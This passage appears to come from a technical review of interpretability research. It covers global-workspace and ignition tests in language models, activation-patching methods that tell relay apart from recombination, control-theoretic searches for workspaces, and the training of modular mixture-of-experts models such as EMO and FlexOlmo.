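The failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. The result for two-step recall matters most for the claim that the model reasons through an intermediate concept. A model might have a general direction for Frenchness that contributes to both "France" and "Paris". It could then combine Frenchness with "capital city" in one step, and swapping "France" would change the answer even though "France" was not an intermediate step. Nanda thinks this may explain the Qwen result, since the questions were easy. This explanation is less likely for Claude, because the intermediate swap took effect earlier in that model.

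In the Qwen work, Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" unexpectedly appeared in the readout after ambiguous text, such as puns and lines of poetry. Pushing the stream away from the directions for these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The result is preliminary, and the intervention may simply have disrupted the model. If it holds up, some J-space content may affect what kind of processing happens next, making it partly a mode signal as well as a content signal.

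### Is there ignition?

In the brain, according to Dehaene and Naccache, content enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying jump in activity. A weak stimulus causes a brief local response, while one just above the threshold for ignition produces widespread, sustained activity. At the threshold, the same stimulus can produce either response. Ignition is important for coordination because it commits the whole system to one interpretation.

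The first draft of the paper contained no test of this, and Dehaene and Naccache asked for one. Gurnee and colleagues then made ambiguous inputs by mixing the vectors of two country names:

e = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

They put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and raised α from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from country B to country A as α rose. From about layer 38, it stayed close to country B, then switched abruptly to country A at some value of α. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, the activation in the middle layers was usually close to one country, and which one depended on the sentence.

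This measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes where the workspace band begins. The change resembles ignition, but a series of non-linear layers could also sharpen a mixture into one of two familiar inputs without competition for a limited space. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the process matches ignition in the brain. They also found that a model had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic in its J-space while holding another concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache describe this interference as moderate and say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

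Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tried to measure ignition in 12 smaller language models, with between 70 million and 9.2 billion parameters. The method trains a probe at every layer to detect something about the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ:

accuracy(ℓ) = y_min + (y_max − y_min)/(1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

The index, β, is the steepness of the rise. It averaged 130.0 for ordinary transformers and 68.7 for two Mamba models, which process text without attention. With shuffled labels, the average across 11 of the models fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index depends on real information in the text.

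Rahbar interprets the gap between transformers and Mamba as a sign that attention works as a global broadcast. But the two groups overlap, since the smaller Mamba model scored 111.5, higher than two of the nine transformers. The designs also differ in ways besides attention. Almost a quarter of the fits reached the maximum allowed value of 300. Excluding them raised the ratio between the groups from 1.9 to 2.1, but the size of the index is still hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, the main part of the rise takes about 4.39/β layers, which is 0.03 layers for transformers and 0.06 for Mamba. Taken literally, both rises are much too abrupt to distinguish with probes placed one layer apart.

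Three of Rahbar's four advance predictions were not confirmed as stated. The index did not rise steadily with model size or input clarity, and several models scored highest when the input was badly corrupted. Huginn, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, was predicted to score higher than the average transformer but scored lower. However, it scored 234.8 when Rahbar measured the rise across repetitions instead of layers.

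The index also measures something different from ignition in the brain. Neuroscientists increase the strength of a stimulus and look for a jump in the response, whereas Rahbar holds the input fixed and looks for a jump between layers. A successful probe also doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the information it detects. The experiment with mixed country names is closer to the test that Dehaene and Naccache asked for, but it doesn't establish a broadcast either.

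### A broadcast that runs one way

In the brain, a workspace sends content back to the regions that produced it, and these loops can sustain the content. A transformer has no such loops while it processes a token, so anything written at layer 60 can reach only later layers. Attention doesn't change this, because a head at a given layer reads the other tokens' vectors at that same depth.

Information from later layers can return to the first layers only through the output, when the model writes a token and then reads it as input. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one can carry at most about 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers in the residual stream can hold. An early circuit can write to the J-space, but it can't read what later circuits do with its contribution, except through the text.

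Gurnee and colleagues argue that depth can partly substitute for recurrence, because a stack of layers can imitate a loop for as many steps as it has layers. Dehaene and Naccache accept that depth and repeatedly generating tokens may partly make up for the missing loops, but they still consider the lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference. One-way broadcast seems to be enough for short tasks, such as finding the number of legs on a spider. Sustained coordination, in which modules repeatedly respond to each other, would probably have to go through the text the model generates.

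The replies differ more sharply on consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, and they see many of the ingredients in Claude. Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness from research into the internal workings of language models so far, but they remain highly uncertain whether there is any subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

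### Broadcast to what?

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that people can mean by "global workspace." The weakest is that a model has some representations it can report and use flexibly, which they think the evidence strongly supports. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what happens next. They see signs of this but aren't fully convinced. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace in the original sense, connecting specialist modules that each receive the same content.

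Gurnee and colleagues state that they provide no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of clearly encapsulated modules with specific functions. Their experiments show that several functions respond to the same content, but these functions are kinds of questions, such as "name the capital", and the experiments don't identify which parts of the network carry them out. Two functions might use entirely separate circuits or almost the same one.

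Without modules, it is also less clear what "global" means. In the original theory, a broadcast is global if it reaches every module, even though much of the computation inside each module never uses it. In a network of many overlapping circuits, only some circuits read the J-space, and there is no list of modules for checking whether it reaches them all. The specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found might be a start on such a list, but none of these experiments tested whether those neurons read the J-space.

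## How can one test whether modules use what is broadcast?

Even if a channel reaches every module in a network, the modules may not compute anything with what they receive. Suppose one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. The network needs both facts to answer "Where is the football?" The first module could broadcast the holder's name, and the second could look up that person's location in its own memory. This is recombination, the kind of use that global workspace theory describes. Relay is also possible if the first module has learned the locations too, because it could then work out the answer by itself and broadcast "kitchen" for the second module to repeat.

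Accuracy can't distinguish recombination from relay, because both produce the right answer. Ablation can't either, because cutting the channel makes the network fail in both cases.

### Room, kitchen or hospital

Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu describe a test of whether modules use what is broadcast in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (November 2026). It is a form of activation patching with carefully chosen inputs. They run the network on one input but replace the first module's message with the message it sent on another input, called the donor.

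The original input puts Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The donor input gives the football to Bill and puts him in the kitchen. If the second module does not use the transplanted message, the network still answers "room". If the message contains a finished answer and the second module relays it, the network answers "kitchen". If the message contains only Bill's name, the second module looks him up in its own memory, which still comes from the original input, and the network answers "hospital". He and Wu call this the hybrid answer because it is right only for a mixture of the two inputs.

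In a standard patching experiment, the two inputs would differ in who has the football, but Bill would be in the hospital in both. Relay and recombination would then both predict "hospital", so the experiment couldn't distinguish between them.

Having each explanation predict a different answer is an older idea. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, took the middle-layer residual stream from a prompt that asked for the city in a story and inserted it into a prompt with a different story and question. The model then named the city in the second story. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) used the same logic to distinguish three ways a model might retrieve items from its prompt.

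He and Wu also checked the test on small networks that could, by design, only relay or only recombine. The test identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

### A model with only one channel

Information in a large pretrained model can usually travel between parts by many routes. He and Wu therefore began with a language model of 6.9 million parameters, small enough to list every route. It has four recurrent modules. One reads who holds which object, another reads who is where, and the other two have no memory and only compete for the workspace. Each input describes four objects, four people and four locations.

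The model computes each token of its answer in four rounds. In every round, each module writes a packet, and the packets compete with each other and with an empty option. The next broadcast is a weighted sum of the packets:

b_(r+1) = Σ_e π_e p_e

Here p_e is the packet from module e, and π_e is the share it wins. All the modules receive the same broadcast, which affects what the two memory readers look up in the next round. The output layer can't read the workspace, so a broadcast can change the answer only through the receiver, the module that gives the answer. Training rewards only the final answers, so the model has to learn both what to broadcast and how to use it.

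He and Wu applied four tests:

| Test | Intervention | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Set every broadcast to zero | Does the model need the channel? |
| Content | Replace one packet with the donor's | Does the receiver ignore, relay or recombine it? |
| Mechanism | Change only the receiver's memory queries | How does the content affect the answer? |
| Breadth | Send one packet to three receivers | Can several modules use the same broadcast? |

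Four trained copies of the model correctly answered 98% of new questions that required both memories. Switching off the workspace lowered their accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that one memory could answer. With the workspace off, they scored 21–27% on the questions that required both memories. The best possible guesses from the receiver's memory alone would score 46–53%, so the models depended on the workspace more than the design required.

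The content test showed recombination. The models gave the hybrid answer in 0.4% of 2,048 cases without the transplant and in 97.2% with it. After the transplant, they gave the donor's answer in 1.0% of cases and the original answer in 0.7%.

### Changing what the receiver looks up

A transplanted packet could change the answer by changing what the receiver retrieves from its memory or by changing the receiver's internal state directly. To find out which, He and Wu first kept the transplant but restored the receiver's original memory queries. The original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. They then kept the original broadcast but gave the receiver the queries that the transplant had produced, which reproduced the transplant's answer in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

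Neither result would be enough alone. Suppose the effect on the answer is b × q, where the broadcast b and the query q are both 0 originally and both 1 after the transplant. Restoring the original query removes the effect, which could suggest that the query explains all of it. But installing the new query alone has no effect, so the changed broadcast must also act in some other way. In the trained models, changing the queries was both necessary and sufficient for the effect in nearly every case.

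The queries also specified whom to look up. A second donor input gave the football to a third person, Cara. Installing only the queries from that input produced Cara's location in the original input in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without any intervention. Random changes of the same size to the queries preserved 93–97% of the transplant's effect.

For the breadth test, He and Wu trained a variant in which one module had information about who held what, and three receivers had information about people's locations, colours and access rights. A single transplanted packet made all three receivers give their own hybrid answers in 84% of 1,024 trials, compared with 3% without the transplant. The receivers never all copied the donor's answers. This is a small but direct demonstration that modules can each use a global signal in their own way.

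### Training decides which module computes

The same architecture can also learn to relay. He and Wu trained two models in which the first module could read both memories. In one of them, they randomised the receiver's records during training, so only the first module could work out the answer. Otherwise the two models had the same design and training. These are the results on 512 new questions with intact records:

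| Measure | Trained with random receiver records | Trained with intact records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 512 | 510 |
| Correct answers with the workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Donor's answer after a standard patch | 512 | 512 |
| Donor's answer after the three-answer transplant | 512 | 0 |
| Hybrid answer after the three-answer transplant | 0 | 512 |

The three-answer transplant shows that one model relays and the other recombines, a difference that accuracy, ablation and a standard patch do not reveal. As a further check, He and Wu changed the records in one module at a time. The answers followed the first module's records in the relaying model and the receiver's records in the recombining model.

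Randomising the receiver's records in only a quarter of the training examples was enough to make four further models relay in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. When the records were always intact, models recombined even if one module could have answered alone. This held for all eight models that He and Wu trained from an earlier checkpoint and all eight they trained from scratch. In these tasks, at least, training seems to favour recombination unless the receiver's records are unreliable.

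A model can also work without using its broadcast. He and Wu trained another design with four modules, competition for a workspace and a broadcast to every module, but they let one module read all the records and the output layer read the workspace. Two such models answered every question in both test sets correctly. Setting the broadcast to zero for the modules or replacing it with a donor's changed none of the 2,048 answers tested. The module with all the records could chain its own lookups, so it didn't need information from the others. The workspace still had some use as a store for the output layer, since wiping it there reduced the number of correct answers by 405.

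A diagram of this model would show all the parts of a global workspace. This is a problem for judging whether AI systems might be conscious by checking which components they have.

Ablation can also make a channel look less important than it is. He and Wu added a second route between the two memory readers and switched off the workspace in half the training examples. When they then set the workspace to zero, two such models gave only 22 and 6 fewer correct answers out of 512. But transplants changed 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size, which shows that the models used the workspace even though they performed nearly as well without it. Replacing the broadcast with one from an unrelated input, another common form of ablation, reduced correct answers by 96 and 84, so the channel's apparent importance also depended on the type of ablation.

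### From toy models to pretrained ones

He and Wu ran the content and mechanism tests on one pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first answered a question about ownership by naming a person. The next message gave it a list of names and locker codes and asked for the code of the person it had just named. He and Wu replaced the layer 4 residual stream at the name with the stream from a donor input that led to a different name.

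The number of hybrid answers rose from 12 to 71 out of 128. The transplant changed 72 answers in total. In 70 of these, restoring the original attention pattern in layers 20–27 brought back the original answer, and installing the new pattern alone reproduced the new one. Random attention patterns that differed by the same amount passed both tests in only 2 of the 72. The name therefore seems to determine where in the list the model attends.

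This is a much easier case than an internal workspace, because the model had written the message as a word and the researchers knew where it was. The name also came before the list, and a transformer's tokens can't read later ones, so the transplanted vector couldn't have contained the donor's locker code. The experiment could therefore distinguish using the name from ignoring it, but it gave relay little chance to occur. The name also wasn't the only route, since the model still got 69 of 128 answers right, down from 100, when the researchers disrupted what later tokens could read from it.

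Another difficulty is that in larger models the result can depend on the layer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks. In one example, the right answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the donor. The researchers transplanted the stream at the last token of the prompt from the donor to the original. Between layers 34 and 52, this changed the answer to "beer", the other drink in the original story. After layer 56, it changed the answer to "tea".

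Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model first holds a pointer to one of the drinks, such as "the first one mentioned", and retrieves the drink only between layers 52 and 56. A transplant before the retrieval looks like recombination and one after it looks like relay, although the model does the same computation in both experiments. A test at one depth therefore can't establish how a model uses a channel that spans many layers.

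### Finding a workspace from its dynamics

He and Wu's tests require a researcher to know where the channel is. In *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, Kanai (2026) asks which part of a network, if any, acts as a workspace. Kanai calls such a part a Global Mediation Workspace. It receives activity from the rest of the network, transforms it and sends it back in a form that affects many other parts.

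The method picks a candidate group of units and treats everything else as its surroundings. In the simplest version, the group's state z changes by

z_(t+1) = Az_t + Bu_t

and its effect on the rest of the network is

y_t = Cz_t

where u is the activity of the rest of the network. The matrix B describes how the rest drives the group, A how activity moves within the group, and C how the group affects the rest.

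Reachability measures which internal states the rest of the network can produce in the group over L steps. The reachability matrix is [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(L−1)B]. Observability measures which internal states make a difference to the rest. Its matrix stacks C, CA, CA² and so on, up to CA^(L−1). Multiplying the observability matrix by the reachability matrix gives a table whose entries are

CA^(i+j)B

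Each entry describes activity that enters the group, circulates for i + j steps and leaves. The singular values of this table are the strengths of the separate routes, or modes, through the group.

The product matters because a group can be good at both receiving and sending without passing on what it receives. Suppose one unit in the group only receives, another only sends, and no link connects them. The rest of the network can change the first unit's state, and the second unit can affect the rest of the network, but no information passes through the group.

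Kanai describes a candidate with four numbers, including capacity and alignment. Capacity is the largest total strength the modes could have, given how strongly the group receives and sends. Alignment is the fraction of this capacity that the group achieves, which depends on how much the states it can be driven into are also the ones that affect the rest. If both links to the outside have strength 1, the group with separate receiving and sending units has a capacity of 1 and an alignment of 0. A single unit that receives and sends with the same strengths has a capacity and an alignment of 1 when L is 1.

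The third number comes from the effective number of modes:

D = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is mode i's share of the total strength. Four equal modes have shares of 0.25 each, which gives D = 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum in the exponent is about 0.17 and D is about 1.2, so the group has barely more than one useful mode. Kanai divides D by the number of units in the group, so that 1 is the maximum.

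The last number, breadth, applies the same formula to pairs of modules outside the group. It is 1 if the group carries activity equally from every module to every module. With four modules, it is 1/16 if the group carries activity from only one module to one other.

### Hubs and other decoys

Kanai tested these measures on a simulated network of 64 units, 48 of which formed four specialist modules. The other 16 were divided equally among a planted workspace and three decoys: units that mostly sent, units that mostly received, and a hub whose units were strongly connected to everything, but had nearly identical inputs and outputs. A fourth decoy combined two senders with two receivers.

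| Group of four units | Capacity | Alignment | Effective modes | Breadth | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted workspace | 3.70 | 0.98 | 3.84 | 0.93 | 3.24 |
| Hub | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Two senders and two receivers | 2.78 | 0.15 | 2.96 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| One unit from each module | 0.77 | 0.87 | 3.73 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Receivers | 0.11 | 0.97 | 3.48 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
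| Senders | 0.15 | 0.90 | 3.40 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

The combined score multiplies the four measures, after dividing the effective number of modes by four. It ranked the planted workspace first among all 635,376 possible groups of four, while total connection strength ranked it 36th. A simpler measure, which added up access in both directions without requiring a route through the group, ranked the mixture of senders and receivers above the real workspace. The hub failed because it had only one mode. It might still work as a gain signal, which needs to carry only one number, but it couldn't pass on varied content.

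In 45 of 50 other simulated networks, a faster search found exactly the four planted units. This is good evidence that the method can find the structure it describes, though Kanai built that structure into the networks. Betweenness, a conventional measure that counts the shortest paths running through a unit, also ranked the planted workspace first in the original network, but it doesn't measure how many separate modes the group has.

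Real networks are harder to analyze because their units are non-linear, so the matrices depend on what the network is doing. Kanai handles this by measuring how small changes spread at each moment. In one simulation, a group could connect the other parts all along, but it did so only when a change of context opened a route inside it. Kanai suggests that ignition could be a sudden rise in this kind of alignment.

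### Anaesthetised monkeys

Kanai also tested whether the measures work on real data by applying them to electrical recordings from the brains of four macaques, made on 11 days. With groups of four recording sites, capacity under deep anaesthesia was 2.36 times its waking level, and alignment was 0.91 times its waking level. Capacity rose in every animal. The number of modes and the breadth also tended to fall, but the drop was clear only in the largest groups tested, and results varied between animals.

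The combined score roughly doubled under anaesthesia, so treating it as a measure of consciousness would imply that the monkeys were more conscious when anaesthetised than when awake. Brain activity under this anaesthetic is slow, strong and predictable, which increases capacity without making the brain better at connecting its parts. Kanai keeps the four measures separate for this reason and does not present the recordings as a test of global workspace theory.

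### What would it take to test a large model?

Kanai's method can suggest where a workspace might be without anyone knowing what its activity means. But it can't distinguish relay from recombination, because a group that only passed finished answers between modules could also have high capacity, alignment and breadth. The method of He and Wu can distinguish the two, but only after someone has found the message and the parts that read it.

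Kanai's search would be hard to scale. A network of 64 units has 635,376 groups of four, while one with 4,096 units has about 12 trillion, and a useful workspace would probably need more than four units. Researchers also have to choose the group's size and how to divide the remaining units into modules. Adding units can keep raising the combined score, so the score can't be used to determine where the workspace ends.

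The J-space raises a further problem because it consists of directions in the residual stream, not units. Kanai considers such candidates but notes that an arbitrary set of directions mixes the group with its surroundings, which makes it unclear what counts as entering or leaving the group. One could perhaps treat a transformer's successive layers as time steps, with different matrices at each layer. Activity would then always return to later components than the ones it came from.

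Artificial networks have an advantage over brains because researchers with access to a model can calculate its derivatives directly, which avoids much of the observation needed when only its activity is available. In one of Kanai's simulations, a method that used only the network's activity ranked the planted workspace 36,319th after 500 observed steps and first after 32,000. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) calculates derivatives for a trained network at a single input, combining how strongly the input drives each internal direction with how strongly that direction affects the output.

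*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) warns that choosing directions only by their effect on the output can select ones that affect it strongly but that real data rarely activate. The Jacobian lens also chooses directions by their effect on the output, so a test for a workspace should separately measure how strongly different parts of the model write to them.

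The main difficulty with He and Wu's content test is finding questions with three different answers. Much of what a language model knows is in its weights, which are the same for every prompt, so if a researcher replaces "spider" with "ant" in a question about legs, a relayed answer and a fresh lookup both give 6. One solution is to put the facts in the prompt, as He and Wu did with the locker codes. Another is to have the donor prompt ask a different question. If the original prompt asks for the capital of France and the donor asks for the currency of China, a model that ignores the transplant should answer "Paris", one that relays the donor's answer should say "yuan", and one that combines the donor's country with the original question should say "Beijing".

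In an experiment resembling the breadth test, Gurnee and colleagues found that the same edit from France to China changed the answers to four kinds of question. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* reports similar effects in models that process images and text. But neither result establishes that separate modules read the edited content. To show that, a researcher would have to identify the receiving modules, restore the original input to one at a time while leaving the edit in place for the others, and check that only that module's answer returns to the original.

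He and Wu propose inserting a workspace like theirs between specialist parts of a pretrained transformer. The residual stream would probably still let those parts communicate without the workspace, so switching it off might have little effect even if they used it. Their experiment with a second route suggests that transplants could still detect whether the parts use the workspace.

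## Can large models be built from parts that also work alone?

A workspace needs specialist parts to connect. Ordinary mixtures of experts don't provide parts that work alone, although each expert is a separate block of weights that most tokens don't use. If one stable group of experts handled biology, someone who needed only biology could load that group without the others. To make this possible, researchers have changed how they train the experts.

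### Why ordinary experts don't work alone

A router picks experts separately for each token, and ordinary training doesn't encourage it to pick the same ones for the next token. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and each token uses eight. If the choices were random, a passage of 50 tokens would use about 96% of the experts.

Real routers don't choose experts at random, but their choices often depend more on the kind of word than on the subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by the probabilities that a standard router gave to each expert. The groups corresponded to things like prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Nearly every text contains all of these, so it needs most of the experts.

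*RouterInterp* (2026) instead describes each expert as handling a collection of unrelated "micro-domains", or narrow features of many subjects. On either account, no small group of experts covers a whole subject. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that we shouldn't expect a router's groupings to match human ones unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* tested Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters, by picking out the 16 experts with the strongest preference for each of six kinds of text and disabling one group at a time. Only the Arabic group passed every test. Disabling it raised the prediction loss by 1.80 nats on Arabic and by at most 0.43 on the other languages. Disabling the maths group lowered accuracy by 16 points on a maths test but also by 11 points on a general reasoning test, though these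 tests had only 25 and 80 questions. These results agree with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that languages separate more cleanly than subjects.

### One pool of experts per document

EMO, the model that Wang and colleagues trained, uses the fact that the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject. During training, it must route all the tokens in a document to experts from one shared pool. The documents don't need subject labels.

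For each token t, the router first gives every expert i a probability p_t(i). The method averages these over the document's T tokens:

p̄(i) = (1/T) Σ_t p_t(i)

The d experts with the highest averages form the pool D. Experts outside the pool get a probability of zero, and the probabilities of those inside it are rescaled to add up to 1:

p̂_t(i) = p_t(i) / Σ_(j in D) p_t(j)

Each token then uses the k experts with the highest rescaled probabilities. Here is a made-up document of three tokens, with four experts, a pool of two and one expert per token:

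| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. Tokens 1 and 3 keep their first choices, but token 2 can no longer use expert 3. It goes to expert 1 instead, with a weight of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.67, and training adjusts expert 1 to process it. A pool that regularly handles medical texts therefore has to learn to process their prepositions as well as their medical content.

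In EMO, the router chooses among 127 experts, and one other expert is active for every token. Wang and colleagues first fixed the pool size at 32, but the model then worked best with exactly 32 experts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 29.6% with eight experts, 36.6% with 32 and 33.6% with all 128. They therefore drew a new pool size at random for each document, from eight to all the experts. This raised the three scores to 33.7%, 37.0% and 38.1%.

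### Balancing across many documents

Without some correction, a router tends to overuse a few experts. The ones it picks early get more training, which makes them better and more likely to be picked again. An expert that never gets picked receives no training signal, so it can't improve. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on sparse mixtures of experts, added penalties for uneven use and found that the model was much worse without any penalty.

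A common version of the penalty is

L = N Σ_i f_i P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of selections that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives it. The penalty is 1 when use is perfectly even and N when everything goes to one expert.

This can work directly against a shared pool. Developers split each training batch among many processors, and each processor usually calculates the penalty from only the few texts it holds. Suppose there are four experts. One processor has a maths text that uses experts 1 and 2 equally, and another has a code text that uses experts 3 and 4 equally. Each processor calculates a penalty of

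4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2

so training pushes both texts to spread over all four experts. If the processors combine their selection counts, f_i becomes ¼ for every expert, and each penalty falls to

4 × (¼ × ½ + ¼ × ½) = 1

Different texts can now use different experts, as long as the batch as a whole uses them evenly. Wang and colleagues report that training EMO was unstable without this change.

The change also helps ordinary mixtures of experts. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 15-billion-parameter model with the balance calculated over either 16 or 512 text sequences. With 512, the model scored 54.3% rather than 48.1% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and 60.8% rather than 60.0% on MMLU. Its experts also developed clearer preferences for particular subjects.

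A larger sample could have helped just by giving more accurate counts. To rule this out, Qiu and colleagues counted only a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than what one processor holds. A small model trained this way did almost as well as one trained with the full counts. The variety of the texts therefore seems to matter more than the number of tokens.

### Is the pool a signal or a controller?

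Like a global signal, the pool applies to every token in a document, and each token combines it with its own scores, so two tokens can use different experts from the same pool. The pool comes from averaging the tokens' preferences, and no component plans the computation.

But the pool, like a router, also acts somewhat like a central controller, because experts outside it can't run and the pool is fixed for a whole document instead of a single token.

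The pool is also mainly a training device. Its average includes tokens from later in the document, which a model writing new text doesn't have yet. With all experts available, the trained model can route tokens without restriction. Wang and colleagues found that the first token of a document has its own pattern of experts, and that the model then usually switches to another pattern, which it often keeps for the rest of the document. Something in the residual stream presumably keeps the choices consistent, which would be much closer to coordination by a global signal, but their experiments don't identify what it is.

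### What a quarter of the experts can do

EMO has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for each token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. They also trained a standard mixture of experts of the same design on the same data.

To extract a part for one subject, the researchers ran a few examples through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by their average probability, and deleted all but the top ones. A single example was enough if it included worked demonstrations. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The same reductions lowered the standard model's accuracy by about 10 and 15 points, respectively.

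MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Losing 15 points would leave the standard model at about 27%, barely better than guessing. EMO scored 39.9% with the same number of experts, keeping 84% of its margin over guessing. A more elaborate way of choosing experts didn't restore the standard model's performance.

The difference also appears in the models' answers. In one question, Harry slept nine hours and James slept two thirds as long, and the models had to work out how much longer Harry slept. With eight experts, EMO worked out the correct answer, three hours, while the standard model produced a string of repeated numbers.

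EMO's experts also had different specialities. Its groups of tokens corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics, and film and book reviews. This division was weak in the early layers and clearer in the later ones.

The modular training did have a cost when the whole model was in use:

| Model | Training tokens | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five generation tests | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
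|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 trillion | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 1 trillion | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| Standard | 130 billion | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| EMO | 130 billion | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |

EMO trails the standard model on four of the five measures at both training lengths, although Wang and colleagues describe it as matching. After 1 trillion tokens, its average across the five is about one point lower. That is a small loss in exchange for parts that work separately, though it could matter to a developer who always runs the whole model.

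"Working alone" also has a limited meaning here, because each extracted part still includes the attention layers and the expert that is always active. Wang and colleagues tested whether a subject's experts work without the others, but they did not test whether the remaining experts still work when that subject's experts are removed, so the study does not show a double dissociation.

The MMLU averages for EMO also leave out the "other" category, which mixes questions from many fields. EMO's parts did worse on that category than models of the same size trained from scratch, but as well or better on specific subjects. This is expected if the parts are specialised, but it means a small part of EMO is a poor substitute for a small general model.

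### Can an existing model become modular?

Wang and colleagues also took the standard model after its 1 trillion tokens and used the pools only during the final 50 billion. These are the MMLU scores:

| Experts kept | Pools throughout training | Pools only in the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With a quarter of the experts, the converted model lost 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for EMO and about 10 for the standard model. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit from about 5% of the training, so trying the method on a larger existing model would take less compute.

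The choice of objective seems to matter more than the general aim of making experts specialise. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had already tried to produce a modular mixture of experts without subject labels. Their training maximised

H(m) − H(m | x)

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly spread a set of probabilities is. The first term is high when a batch uses all the modules evenly. The second is low when the router is confident about which modules each token x should use.

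Shen and colleagues reported that after fine-tuning the model on a task, they could remove the modules it no longer used without losing performance. But they compared the model only with ordinary transformers. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the method, it did no better than a standard mixture of experts, and performance dropped sharply when they kept fewer than 40% of the experts.

A likely reason is that the ModuleFormer objective applies to each token separately. A router that sends prepositions to one expert and proper names to another can score as well as one that separates medicine from politics. EMO's pool prevents the split by word type by making neighbouring tokens share experts.

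### Training the parts separately

Another approach is to train each part on its own subject and join the parts afterwards. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Llama-2 7B and trained them separately on maths, code and Wikipedia. They then combined the MLPs of these copies and the original model into a mixture of experts, averaged the remaining weights, and trained the combined model on another 80 billion tokens.

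The combined model averaged 47.9 across several kinds of test, compared with 44.5 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. But a mixture of experts that started from four identical copies and trained only jointly reached 47.3, using slightly more total computing time, so most of the gain didn't depend on starting with specialists. The main advantage of separate training was that the copies could train without exchanging updates.

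The copies also lost some of the original model's knowledge during separate training. The copy trained on code scored 29.9% on a trivia test, down from 58.5% for the original model. Each copy could work alone, but only on a narrower range of tasks.

Joint training at the end requires all the data to be in one place. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let hospitals, publishers and other organisations contribute experts without sharing their data. Each organisation starts with the same public model and trains a new expert alongside a frozen copy of the public one, keeping the attention layers frozen too.

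All the experts therefore learn to work with the same partner and use the same format, so they don't need the encoders and decoders of VanRullen and Kanai's proposed workspace.

Each organisation also trains a vector r_i that represents its expert in the router. For an input x, the expert's score is

r_i · x + b_i

where b_i is a negative number. Joining the experts only requires putting their vectors into one table, and removing an expert means deleting its vector. The negative b_i compensates for the fact that each expert has competed only with the public model during training, never with the other new experts.

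Shi and colleagues first tested the method with a public model and experts in maths, code and educational text:

| Model | Average of all tests | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Separate models with averaged predictions | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo without the frozen partner | 38.8 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| FlexOlmo with extra router training | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
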